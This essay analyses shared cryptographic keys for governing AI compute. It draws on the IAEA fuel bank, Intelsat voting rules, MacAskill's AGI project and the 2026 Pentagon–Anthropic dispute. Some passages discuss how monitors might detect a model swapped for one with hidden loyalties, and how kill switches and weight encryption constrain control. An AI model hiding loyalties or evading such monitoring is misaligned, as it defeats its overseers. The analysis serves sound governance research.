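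India later sought a fuel reserve. In the State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), the United States promises to support an Indian stockpile for the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies still failed, the two countries would bring together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore supply.

The IAEA now has a fuel bank for countries without such a stockpile. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA. An early proposal would have let countries draw on it when their supplies failed for reasons that were neither technical nor commercial. Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that the agency's director general could judge the reason for a failure without knowing the terms of the supply contracts.

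The IAEA's current criteria are easier to check. Exceptional circumstances must have interrupted the supply to a power plant, and the country must be unable to buy fuel elsewhere. The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the agency's board must not be considering a safeguards problem there. The director general decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the board informed, but the board does not vote on each request. Under these rules, the bank would not have helped India's Tarapur plant in one of the best-known cut-offs, because India refused to open all its sites to inspectors.

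### A rule for compute

These precedents suggest the outline of a rule for compute. Keyholders would approve certain classes of use in advance, each specifying the model, the kind of work, the operator and the maximum compute. One class might let a health ministry run a particular diagnostic model on up to 3,000 chips. To add another hospital, the ministry would notify the keyholders that monitoring was in place, and they would have 30 days to acknowledge the notice.

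Consent would then continue until enough keyholders withdrew it on a listed ground, such as evidence that the operator had replaced the model or shut out inspectors. Commercial advantage and slowing a rival would not be valid grounds. A withdrawal would apply only to the class or site concerned and would lapse after three months unless the keyholders renewed it with written reasons.

Steps that are hard to undo would still need new signatures from the keyholders each time: sending weights to a new site, starting a very large training run and changing the rules. Keyholders can stop an approved service later, but they can't retrieve a model once it has been copied.

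Under this rule, silence would no longer block a use. If three of the seven must act to withdraw consent, a vacant trustee's post helps the host. But the rule also helps a usurper, who no longer needs five signatures. A president who controlled the four keyholders in the host country would only have to stop one of the three foreign keyholders from withdrawing consent. An ally that depends on the host for weapons might refuse to sign for a coup but easily find reasons to do nothing for two weeks.

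Another difficulty is that chip owners can block orders to stop, so continuing consent would have to take the form of short, automatically renewed licences. Three keyholders could still let those licences lapse without a valid reason. Baseline rules on the chip could prevent this for some uses. For the rest, the listed grounds for refusal would have only the force of a treaty. An unexplained refusal would be a clear breach, and the host could retaliate or ask for a review.

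### Hospitals, power grids and defence

A hospital that uses AI to read scans can't wait days for signatures, and a power grid that uses it to balance supply and demand may not be able to wait even minutes. Advance consent would protect both in normal times. As a backup, they would need something like the fuel bank, a reserve of chips that no keyholder can switch off. Computing time can't be stored the way uranium can, so the reserve would have to consist of working machines with their own power supply and copies of the models. The simplest arrangement would be to run the essential services on these machines all the time.

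The reserve should be as small as those services allow, because a president could seize it. Suppose it has 2,000 chips, eight chips run one copy of a model, and each copy handles 50 tasks at once. The reserve could then work on 12,500 tasks, compared with 625,000 for a cluster of 100,000 chips. A reserve of that size might not be able to replace a civil service, but it might still help plan a coup.

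A limit on outside connections could keep the reserve from being used to train new models, though it would not stop a plotter who only wanted text answers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips that exchange data quickly with each other but very slowly with anything else. The outside connection would be fast enough for text answers, but not for the much larger updates that chips share when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

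Defence is a harder case. An air-defence system that needed foreign signatures could fail in the first hour of a war, perhaps because the attacker had won over some keyholders. Few governments would accept that risk. But an army loyal to one person is among the main dangers that keys are meant to prevent, so exempting all military uses would remove much of the protection. A compromise would be to put missile warning and air defence on the reserve, with fixed models, and to require new consent before AI took over policing, domestic surveillance or the command of troops at home. This would not always keep military and domestic uses separate, since a drone that guards the border can also be used in the capital.

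### When a power grab looks like ordinary use

Someone trying to seize power might need only the uses of compute that keyholders have already approved. An AI assistant approved for office work can also draft arrest warrants and sort officials by loyalty. Consent given in advance protects these uses from interruption just as it protects legitimate ones.

GAO's concern about timely warning applies here too. Keyholders can stop a power grab only if

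time to detect it + time to decide + time to stop the chips < time the power grab needs

If monitors need three days to notice a plot, keyholders need two days to agree, and licences last a week, the plotters could have up to twelve days of computing. A halt system as fast as OpenAI's Control Room would cut this to five days, which is still too long if the coup takes a weekend. Monitors would therefore have to recognise the preparations.

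Monitors would need to check which model was running, because plotters might replace the approved model with one loyal to them. A digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal a replacement, but not a hidden loyalty in the approved version. Monitors would also need to know who was giving the instructions and on what scale. Warning signs might include police accounts moving to the president's office, or a ministry's use of AI rising tenfold overnight. The purpose of the work would be hardest to establish, because a list of judges' home addresses, for example, could be part of a plot against them or a plan to protect them.

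Scher and Thiergart say inference is hard to monitor because inspectors would have to know about and watch every copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and watching it closely. This is another reason to require consent for copying. They doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption could reliably identify a chip's work if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. Inspectors could learn more by reading users' requests, but that could expose medical records and military plans to foreign keyholders. An AI system that both sides trusted might read the requests and report only violations, though Scher and Thiergart say this depends on favourable advances in the technology.

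Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than compute inspectors in one respect, because they can measure plutonium and compare it with the records. A large theft should show up as missing material. A similar check on computing time would not reveal a coup that uses approved models on approved chips, because all the time would be accounted for.

It is probably most practical to require new consent when an approved use changes significantly, such as when its scale jumps or the police or army take it over. To avoid needing new consent, plotters would have to keep their changes small, which would slow them down and give monitors more time. But an honest government responding to an invasion or an epidemic might need to make equally large changes, and would have to wait for signatures when delay would do the most harm.

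## Who should hold the keys, and how should their votes count?

The seven-key example gives every keyholder one vote, which a government that owned most of the chips would probably refuse. The United States and its allies had much the same problem with communications satellites in 1964. Only the United States had launched any, but it wanted other countries to help pay for a global network and have some control over it. Their voting rule let the United States decide most things, let its allies object to the important ones, and put a time limit on some objections.

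### Intelsat's 60-day rule

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned the network, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and thought that imposing an American system on others would spoil that victory. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, realised they couldn't, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

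Each member had as many votes as its percentage share of the costs. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the original shares.

| Members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 |
| Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) | 8.5 |

An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the members in favour needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had:

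61 + 12.5 = 73.5

If all of Europe refused, the other four members had only 69.5 votes and the proposal failed. Europe had to stay almost completely united to block it, because blocking took more than 26.5 votes and Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Switzerland had 24.8 between them.

After 60 days without a decision, the margin for four of the fourteen fell to 8.5:

61 + 8.5 = 69.5

The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many votes. If the other three sided with the United States, Europe could therefore delay a launch or a contract but not block it permanently. If Japan had joined the Europeans with its two votes, they could have kept blocking it. The United States also needed other countries' votes, and no single country had enough to make up the difference. Britain, the second-largest member, had 8.4 votes, a tenth of a vote too few.

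According to Forethought, the United States had demanded that Canada, Australia and Japan join the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Comsat, which represented the United States, would have preferred to deal with each European country separately. The Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

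The lower margin applied only to decisions needed to get the first satellites working. Changes to charges or to the agreement itself always needed the full margin of 12.5. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) shows why the early decisions mattered most to Washington. The department expected American bargaining power to be greatest in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. It also expected the Europeans to ask for assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting an American company manage the initial phase. The Europeans got a promise to renegotiate.

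Europe's power to delay was weaker than it looked, because new members diluted everyone's votes. The treaty let newcomers take up to 17% of the total. At that limit the American share would fall to 50.6%, still a majority. (Forethought gives the original share as 60.1%, but the treaty lists 61.0%, and the difference matters because 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%.) The margin of 12.5 stayed the same, and newcomers could supply part of it. If *n* is the percentage of votes held by newcomers outside Europe, the United States could do without Europe from the first day once

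8.5 × (1 − *n*/100) + *n* ≥ 12.5

which happens when *n* reaches about 4.4, provided the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan all agree. Founders of a compute scheme could lose a safeguard in the same way if they fixed a margin and then let in more members.

Intelsat's members seldom needed these rules, since they took most decisions unanimously. They may have agreed because everyone could predict what would happen after 60 days, but they may also have had little to disagree about when it came to satellites.

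The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, ended the American veto. *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* capped each governor on its board at 40% of the votes. A substantive decision passed if it was supported either by at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or by all but three governors, however few votes they had. A governor with 40% could defeat a proposal under the first test, but could block it entirely only if at least three other governors also refused to support it. The board had about twenty governors, and no three of them could block a decision, even if they owned most of the network.

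### A plan for nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill models a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the early Intelsat. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which comes with a draft treaty. The plan is a work in progress, and according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill has become more hesitant about such a project since first writing it.

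The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project. Votes would be allocated according to equity, with 52% of the equity going to the United States and 15% shared among the other eight founders. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote.

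| Decision | What approves it | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of the votes, which the US has alone | The US alone |
| Major, in the proposal | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | The US alone, any four founders, or more than a third of the votes |
| Major, in the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | The US alone, or more than a third of the votes |
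| Unlocking a model's weights | Six of the nine founders | Any four founders |
| Keeping a data centre running | No founder uses its kill switch | Apparently any one founder |

In the main proposal, four founders with a few per cent of the equity could block any major decision, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whom it may be loyal to. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes because chipmaking depends on them, could therefore block a decision together. The five English-speaking founders would need the support of at least one of them for anything major.

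The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders, and MacAskill doesn't explain why. The omission may be an oversight in a plain-English draft, but it would change who controls the project. The eight smaller founders have 15% of the equity, which is never a third of the votes. They would need other countries' help to block a decision, and those countries might not have bought any equity yet.

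The American share of the votes depends on who has bought the 23% and whether the 10% carries votes. The draft ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, so countries in good standing that never joined may have no vote.

| Equity that votes | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
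| All except the 23% for sale (unsold or bought by companies) | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

If the 10% votes, other countries need to buy only slightly more than one percentage point of the 23% to bring the United States below two-thirds. If the 10% doesn't vote, they need to buy more than 11 points. The American share would be highest at the start, before much of the equity had sold, which is also when the project would choose its developer and decide what limits to put on its models. Under the draft, amending the treaty is a major decision too, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the voting rules alone.

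### When the locks and the votes disagree

MacAskill also proposes two physical safeguards against an American takeover, neither of them in the draft treaty. One is to encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and unlock them only when two-thirds of the founders agree. In the footnotes, he suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that turns the key into a point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on that curve. For a threshold of six, the designers choose a curve that any six points determine completely, while five reveal nothing about the key.

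The lock would count founders equally, so the United States would hold one of the key's nine parts. Even if a majority voted to run a model, four founders could keep its weights locked. Six of the other eight could unlock the weights over American objections and run the model in the half of the data centres outside the United States. As long as the weights stayed encrypted, the lock would restore most of the power that the draft treaty takes from the smaller founders. Once the founders had unlocked a model, though, whoever controlled the data centre could try to copy it, and the encryption would no longer protect the weights unless the chips themselves kept them secret.

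The other safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres "which leadership from all founding members have access to". This seems to mean that any one founder could stop a site, although the wording might also allow a joint switch. Under the first reading, New Zealand could shut down a cluster in Texas. It would have this veto over every running data centre even if the smaller founders' 15% were divided by size of economy, which would probably leave it below the 1% it needs for a seat on the project's board.

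A switch that any one of the nine founders can use gives very good protection against a usurper, who would have to win over or deter all eight of the others. But it also makes hold-ups and freezes more likely. If each founder had an independent 1% chance of misusing the switch each year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 8.6% a year and about 60% over ten years. Requiring three founders to act together would cut the yearly figure to less than 0.01%, and a usurper in Washington would still have to neutralise six of the other eight. However, the founders might not act independently, and three that shared a grievance could still stop everything.

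MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might not accept the switches and mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. This version would be a poor tool for extortion, because a founder that carried out its threat would lose its own property. It would also be a much weaker defence. If the fractions followed the founders' equity, the United States would own 78% of the chips, and an American leader who took over the project would keep that 78%.

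### Three keys abroad

If the two allies in the seven-key example also dominate the international body's board, they control three keys, which is enough to block everything the host submits.

One remedy is to count a refusal only if at least one of the blocking keyholders is in the host country. The three foreign keyholders could then no longer stop a use that the executive, the legislature, the trustee and the developer all supported, but they also couldn't stop a leader who had gained control of those four.

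The table uses the earlier assumptions that a usurper captures the four host-country keyholders together and that the three foreign keyholders refuse together. In the last row, the two allies still refuse together, but the international body decides separately.

| Rule | Chance that a grab succeeds | Chance that a legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of seven | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| Any five, or all four in the host country | 10% | 3.8% |
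| Foreign keyholders share one seat, and four of the five seats must approve | 10% | 8.1% |
| Five votes needed, but the host country's four keys count for at most three | 0.28% | 10.3% |
| Any five of seven, and the allies don't vote inside the international body | 2.7% | 4.9% |

When keyholders are linked in this way, the arrangement in the second row offers little beyond a plain four-of-seven rule, which gives 10% and 3.4%.

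The most useful change is to keep the allies out of the international body's decisions. The host and any state with its own key would have to sit out the body's decisions about how to use the body's key. This more than halves the chance of a blocked use and does not change the chance of a grab. The same three keyholders can still block a use, but they are less likely to all want to at the same time. The allies might still pressure the body's other members in private, which would reduce the benefit.

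The choice of allies matters for the same reason. Canada, Australia and Japan were useful to the United States in 1964 because they didn't share all of Europe's interests. A host with two allies in the same trade bloc would do better to replace one of them with a country from elsewhere. That country also shouldn't depend on the host for weapons or chips, since a captured host could easily use that dependence to get its signature. There may not be many countries that meet both conditions.

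### Shared seats and capped votes

Bloc seats are common in international bodies. In Intelsat's early years, two or more small members could share a representative if their combined votes came to at least 1.5%. The permanent agreement also let five or more small members from one region share a governor, however little they had invested.

Giving the three foreign keyholders one shared seat would weaken an ally acting alone. If the seat decided by majority, an ally with a grievance about steel would have to persuade one of the other two to refuse, and blocking a use would still require a host-country seat to refuse as well. However, the four host-country seats could authorise anything by themselves, and any two of them could block a use, so the shared seat performs badly in both columns of the table. It would suit a scheme whose founders worried mainly about a single difficult ally and hardly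 at all about a coup.

Capping the host's votes has the opposite effect. If its four keys count for at most three of the five votes needed, a leader who has captured all four still needs two foreign signatures. The cap doesn't block any more uses when the foreign keyholders always refuse together, because all three would block the use anyway. It blocks more when they disagree, since any two can now stop a use. Combined with a rule that keeps the allies out of the body's decisions, the cap brings the chance of a blocked use back up from 4.9% to 10.8%.

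### Substitutes and rotation

A deputy who signs only when a keyholder is absent would cover the vacant trustee's post and the dissolved legislature, but not the two allies, who are present and refusing to sign. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as absent. A president could arrest the trustee, declare the post vacant and obtain the deputy's signature. The founders could reduce this risk by letting the foreign keyholders decide who is absent, and by naming deputies whom the president does not appoint and cannot easily reach.

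Letting a substitute sign after a keyholder refuses would be a much larger change. Suppose all seven keyholders had a substitute, either member of each pair could sign, and everyone acted independently. A signature would be withheld only if both members of a pair refused, so the chance of a blocked use under five of seven would fall from 2.6% to 0.003%. But a usurper could get a pair's signature by capturing whichever member was easier, so the chance of a successful grab would rise about 21-fold, from 0.018% to 0.37%.

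Rotation limits how long any state can use its key as leverage. Suppose pairs of countries drawn from six allies take turns holding the two ally keys for a year. If two of the six want to freeze the host's projects, they can do so through their own keys and the body only in a year when they serve together. If the pairs are drawn at random, that happens on average once in 15 years. A state that will soon lose its key also has less time to learn how much it can demand, although it has more reason to demand something before its turn ends.

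The same turnover helps a leader who is trying to seize power. If one of the six allies depends on the host for weapons and the pairs take turns in a fixed order, that ally gets a key every third year. A leader who holds the four host-country keys can wait for that year. Drawing the two allies by lot for each request would make the dependent ally's turn harder to predict, but the leader could keep resubmitting the same job. Each draw has a one-in-three chance of including that ally, and the chance of including it at least once in five draws is 87%. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the keyholders who refused it.

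Each change of keyholders would also require updating the chips' rules to accept the new keys and reliably reject the old ones. If the old keys still worked, more people could authorise a use every year.

### Objections that expire

A simple version of Intelsat's time limit would require five signatures at first and four after 60 days. The two allies and the body they dominate could then delay the host's project but not stop it. But a leader who had captured the host country would also have to wait only 60 days. That might be enough time for soldiers, courts or foreign governments to react, if they knew what the request was for. The delay would not help if the leader had submitted the request months earlier as an ordinary training run.

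Intelsat's founders avoided this by always keeping the required vote above what the United States could reach alone. A key scheme could do the same by changing its rule in two steps, with the allies taking no part in the body's decisions throughout.

| | Foreign signatures needed if all four host-country keyholders sign | Chance that a grab succeeds | Chance that a legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
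| First 60 days | 2 | 0.28% | 10.8% |
| Afterwards | 1 | 2.7% | 4.9% |

Two allies acting alone could delay a use for 60 days. To block it for longer, they would need the international body or someone in the host country to also refuse. A captured host would always need at least one signature from abroad.

A keyholder would gain far less from the delay than from a permanent veto. In the earlier example, where a cluster earns 100 over four years, a refusal that lapses after 60 days costs the owner only about 4, so a single veto holder could take about 2 instead of 50. A rival that wants a freeze would get two months instead of two years. It could object to every new request, but a host that expected this would submit its plans two months early.

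The 60-day limit would help urgent work very little, since an attack on the hospitals could be over long before then. Founders would also have to decide when the 60 days start. Intelsat counted from the day a member proposed the matter, so nobody could gain time by asking for more information. For compute, that rule would let a usurper submit hundreds of complicated requests at once and hope that keyholders couldn't examine them all in time.

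A compute scheme should never lower the voting margin required for steps that are hard to undo, such as copying weights to a new site or changing the rules. Intelsat similarly kept the full margin for ten of its fourteen important matters.

### Should major states have their own veto?

The main argument for giving the largest states a veto is that they may not join without one. MacAskill justifies the American majority this way, assuming that the United States is essential and wouldn't accept less influence. The early Intelsat supports that view, since its quotas guaranteed the United States a majority however many countries joined. A veto also protects a state from rules designed to hold back its own chips. And a government that loses a vote about data centres on its soil could send in troops to seize them, so giving it a lawful way to refuse may be safer.

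But each extra veto holder makes it more likely that a use will be blocked, and takes more of the owner's gains. It would also be hard to stop at one veto holder, because China would hardly accept an American veto without its own, and the European Union could demand one too.

Anyone who takes over a keyholding government also gains its veto, and could use it to stop the other keyholders from tightening the rules or removing that state.

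Intelsat's later history suggests that a major state will sometimes give up a veto. Forethought argues that the United States willingly traded long-term influence for speed and early control. The United States wanted high-orbit satellites that could serve developing countries, and it had them by the time it lost its veto. The US armed forces also had their own satellites, which Intelsat's members had no control over.

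That trade would be riskier with AI. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, permanent arrangements would replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The American lead in satellites was likely to shrink, but a lead in AGI might grow, and a state that had controlled AGI for five years might no longer need anyone else's agreement. Its promise to give up a veto would then be unenforceable, like the promises in Fearon's model of preventive war once the balance of power has changed. The founders could reduce this danger by signing the later voting rule at the start and setting a date for the chips to switch to it automatically. But the state with the most to lose would have years to find a way around the switch.

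The 1973 agreement suggests a compromise in which a large state can block a use only if others join it. With nine founders, a use might go ahead if any eight agreed, whatever their share of the equity. The United States would then need one partner to block a use, and it could probably find one if it had evidence of danger. It would have more trouble finding a partner for a dispute about its own tariffs, unless it could pay or threaten one of the other eight.

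A sole veto does the least harm when it covers only the chips on a state's own territory. The government can usually cut the power to those chips anyway, so a formal veto adds little to its leverage. A veto that can stop everyone else's chips adds a great deal, so major states should need partners to use one.

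## How can a hold-up be told from a justified refusal?

If a state needs partners to block a use, a bad-faith refusal is harder to organise, but when enough keyholders do refuse, someone has to work out why. The chip records only that signatures are missing. An ally that is refusing in order to get a lower steel tariff will say it is worried about safety. The host will call any refusal extortion, and so will a president whose coup attempt has been blocked by a justified one.

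Power grabs are rare, which makes it harder to tell a hold-up from a justified refusal. Suppose a host submits 1,000 requests over several years and one of them is an attempted power grab. Under the five-of-seven rule, independent keyholders would block about 26 legitimate requests and might also block the grab. If they did, a reviewer who overturned every refusal would be right about 26 times but would also let the attempted grab through.

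### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, shows how differently two sides can describe the same refusal. The dispute concerned a supplier's contract terms rather than shared keys, so Anthropic had less leverage than a keyholder would. Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 while those limits were in place.

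That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. The Pentagon answered that the law already binds the military and a company should not add limits of its own. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does.

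Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on February 24, 2026. He said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

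On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said troops would never be "held hostage". He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

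The government's case rested largely on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for exceptions to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation. It also gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's requests, or change or shut down a model already in use.

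Two courts reached different results under the two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The law behind that designation covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that this did not describe Anthropic. She also found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

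The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The law behind this designation covers manipulation by "any person", so Anthropic's motives did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, even if it cannot reach versions already installed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at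 sabotage and deception, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, one designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and Lin's ruling has removed the other designation and the wider bans.

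### Four tests of good faith

A reviewer can't read a keyholder's mind, but can check four things about a refusal:

- Does the demand concern the danger that the key exists to prevent?
- Did the keyholder commit to its grounds before the dispute?
- Would it accept a neutral ruling?
- Does it treat similar cases alike?

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic withheld permission for two uses, and the government withheld its business from Anthropic and tried to make others do the same.

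Anthropic's demand is reasonably relevant. The court record shows no request for money or an unrelated favour, and mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could both help someone seize power. The Pentagon's worry that a model might fail during an operation is also a relevant reason to remove Claude from military systems. It is a much weaker reason to ban contractors from using Claude in their non-military business, and Lin found that the law did not authorise that ban.

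The second test is less clear. Anthropic's two limits predated the dispute, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance under those limits and recorded no supply chain risk before March 2026. But a written limit can still leave its author a lot of discretion. The appeals court noted a dispute over whether the limits covered an operation already under way, which left the Pentagon unsure what Claude would do. If Michael's account of the real-time calls is right, Anthropic would have decided each exception itself.

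Neither side did especially well on neutral review. Anthropic challenged the designations in court, but the record contains no offer to let an outsider decide whether a particular use crossed its lines. The Pentagon gave the company a chance to respond only after excluding it, and Hegseth then ruled on the request for reconsideration himself. Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers counts in its favour, because someone holding out for a concession wants the other side to have no alternative.

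The Pentagon wanted the same "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so its demand treated suppliers alike. It is less clear that its designation of Anthropic did. Reuters calls the designation unprecedented, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The appeals court's majority, however, considered Anthropic's refusal of the clause a relevant difference. Anthropic did not single out the military for stricter terms, since it gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. A fuller check would compare the terms it offers other governments.

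The results are mixed for both sides, and they don't settle whether a supplier may refuse a lawful military use. People who think elected officials should decide every such use will object to Anthropic's limits even if the company acted in good faith, while those who think suppliers should be free to refuse will object to the government's penalties even if its fears were sincere. Founders of a key scheme would have to settle who has this authority beforehand, by listing what each keyholder may refuse.

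"Lawful" would be a poor choice for that list on its own, because a key meant to stop a power grab has to work even when the people attempting it control the law. A president who controls the legislature can change the law before submitting the request, and emergency powers may make a new law unnecessary. Nothing in the dispute shows that the Pentagon intended anything like this.

A dishonest keyholder can learn to pass some of these tests. The ally with the steel grievance could stop mentioning steel and always find a technical fault in the host's safety report, but its pattern of refusals might still expose it. Suppose it refused one of 20 requests before the tariff and six of 20 afterwards. If the tariff made no difference and the requests were otherwise alike, at least six of the seven refusals would fall after the tariff only about 5% of the time. That would justify a closer look but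 wouldn't prove extortion, because the host might have started submitting more dangerous jobs. The evidence would also build up slowly, since a host with only a few large training runs a year would take a decade to make 40 requests.

### Banning unrelated conditions

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered a refusal of this kind in 1948. The Soviet Union had said it would support Italy and Finland for UN membership only if Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania joined too. It had no real objection to Italy or Finland. The General Assembly asked the Court whether a member could make its vote depend on conditions that are not in the UN Charter.

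The Court answered no, by nine votes to six. Article 4 of the Charter requires an applicant to be a peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and is able and willing to carry them out. A member may weigh any fact that it can reasonably and in good faith connect with those conditions. But once it accepts that an applicant meets them, it cannot demand that other countries be admitted as well. Four of the dissenting judges argued that admission is a political decision, so members may consider other factors as long as they act in good faith.

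A similar rule for shared keys would forbid an ally from saying "we accept that this job is safe, but lower the tariff first". It would also have given Sweden and the EU a legal argument against some of the ways Turkey and Hungary tied their consent to other issues.

The rule works only against people who state their conditions openly. The Court said that it was judging members' statements about their votes, and that nobody can control the reasoning behind the vote itself. A keyholder could therefore refuse without giving a reason and make its demands in private. The opinion was also only advisory, and the deadlock over new members lasted until December 1955, when the UN admitted 16 countries as a package, including all five from the original dispute. The deadlock therefore ended with the kind of bargain the Court had ruled out, so a strict ban on linkage could also remove a useful way to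 settle a dispute.

The rule does little to hinder resistance to a power grab if the permitted grounds are broad enough, because a keyholder who suspects a coup can cite that suspicion. But if the list mentions only large training runs and cyber-weapons, a president who wants to use the compute to sort officials by loyalty could object that this use is not on it. Founders could add a general ground, such as credible evidence that the use would help someone take or keep power illegitimately. Extortionists would then cite it too, and someone would have to judge the evidence.

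### Making a veto holder explain itself

In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a proposal led by Liechtenstein. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto. The member that cast it gets priority on the list of speakers but does not have to attend.

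The Assembly held its first such debate that June, after China and Russia had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Permanent members have kept using the veto. Russia blocked a resolution condemning its claimed annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and the United States blocked several calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The prospect of a debate may have discouraged other vetoes, but there would be little evidence if it had.

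For shared keys, this rule is attractive because it gives a usurper no new way to start the chips. A president who won the debate, or bribed half of those taking part, would still lack the required signatures. The debate would also draw attention to the request, which is useful when most people haven't noticed that someone is preparing a coup. And it would put each party's reasons on record for use in the tests of good faith, since an ally that calls a job unsafe in March will find it awkward to approve an identical one in June.

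Publicity can also do harm. A keyholder may know about a plot only through an informant, and explaining its refusal publicly could get the informant killed. A closed session with a few cleared representatives would reduce that danger, but it would also reduce the pressure to be honest. Public debate can also make a hold-up harder to settle, as Schelling's argument about public commitments implies. And ten working days is too long for hospitals expecting an attack that week.

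### Compensation in place of a veto

Neither of those devices takes away the power to refuse. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described a way to do so in their 1972 article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must pay whatever price its owner will accept. Under a liability rule, others can take the right without permission if they pay a price that a court or other outsider sets.

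Their example is a town that wants a park on land belonging to 1,000 people. The town's 100,000 residents would each pay $100, or $10 million in all, while the owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it fails if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land and pay its assessed value.

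A scheme could treat some keyholders the same way, letting them object to a job and claim compensation for any harm it did them, but not stop it. In the earlier bargaining example, a veto holder with no costs of its own could take 50 of the 100 a job was worth. With only a right to compensation, the ally with the steel grievance would get nothing, because repairing hospital software doesn't harm it.

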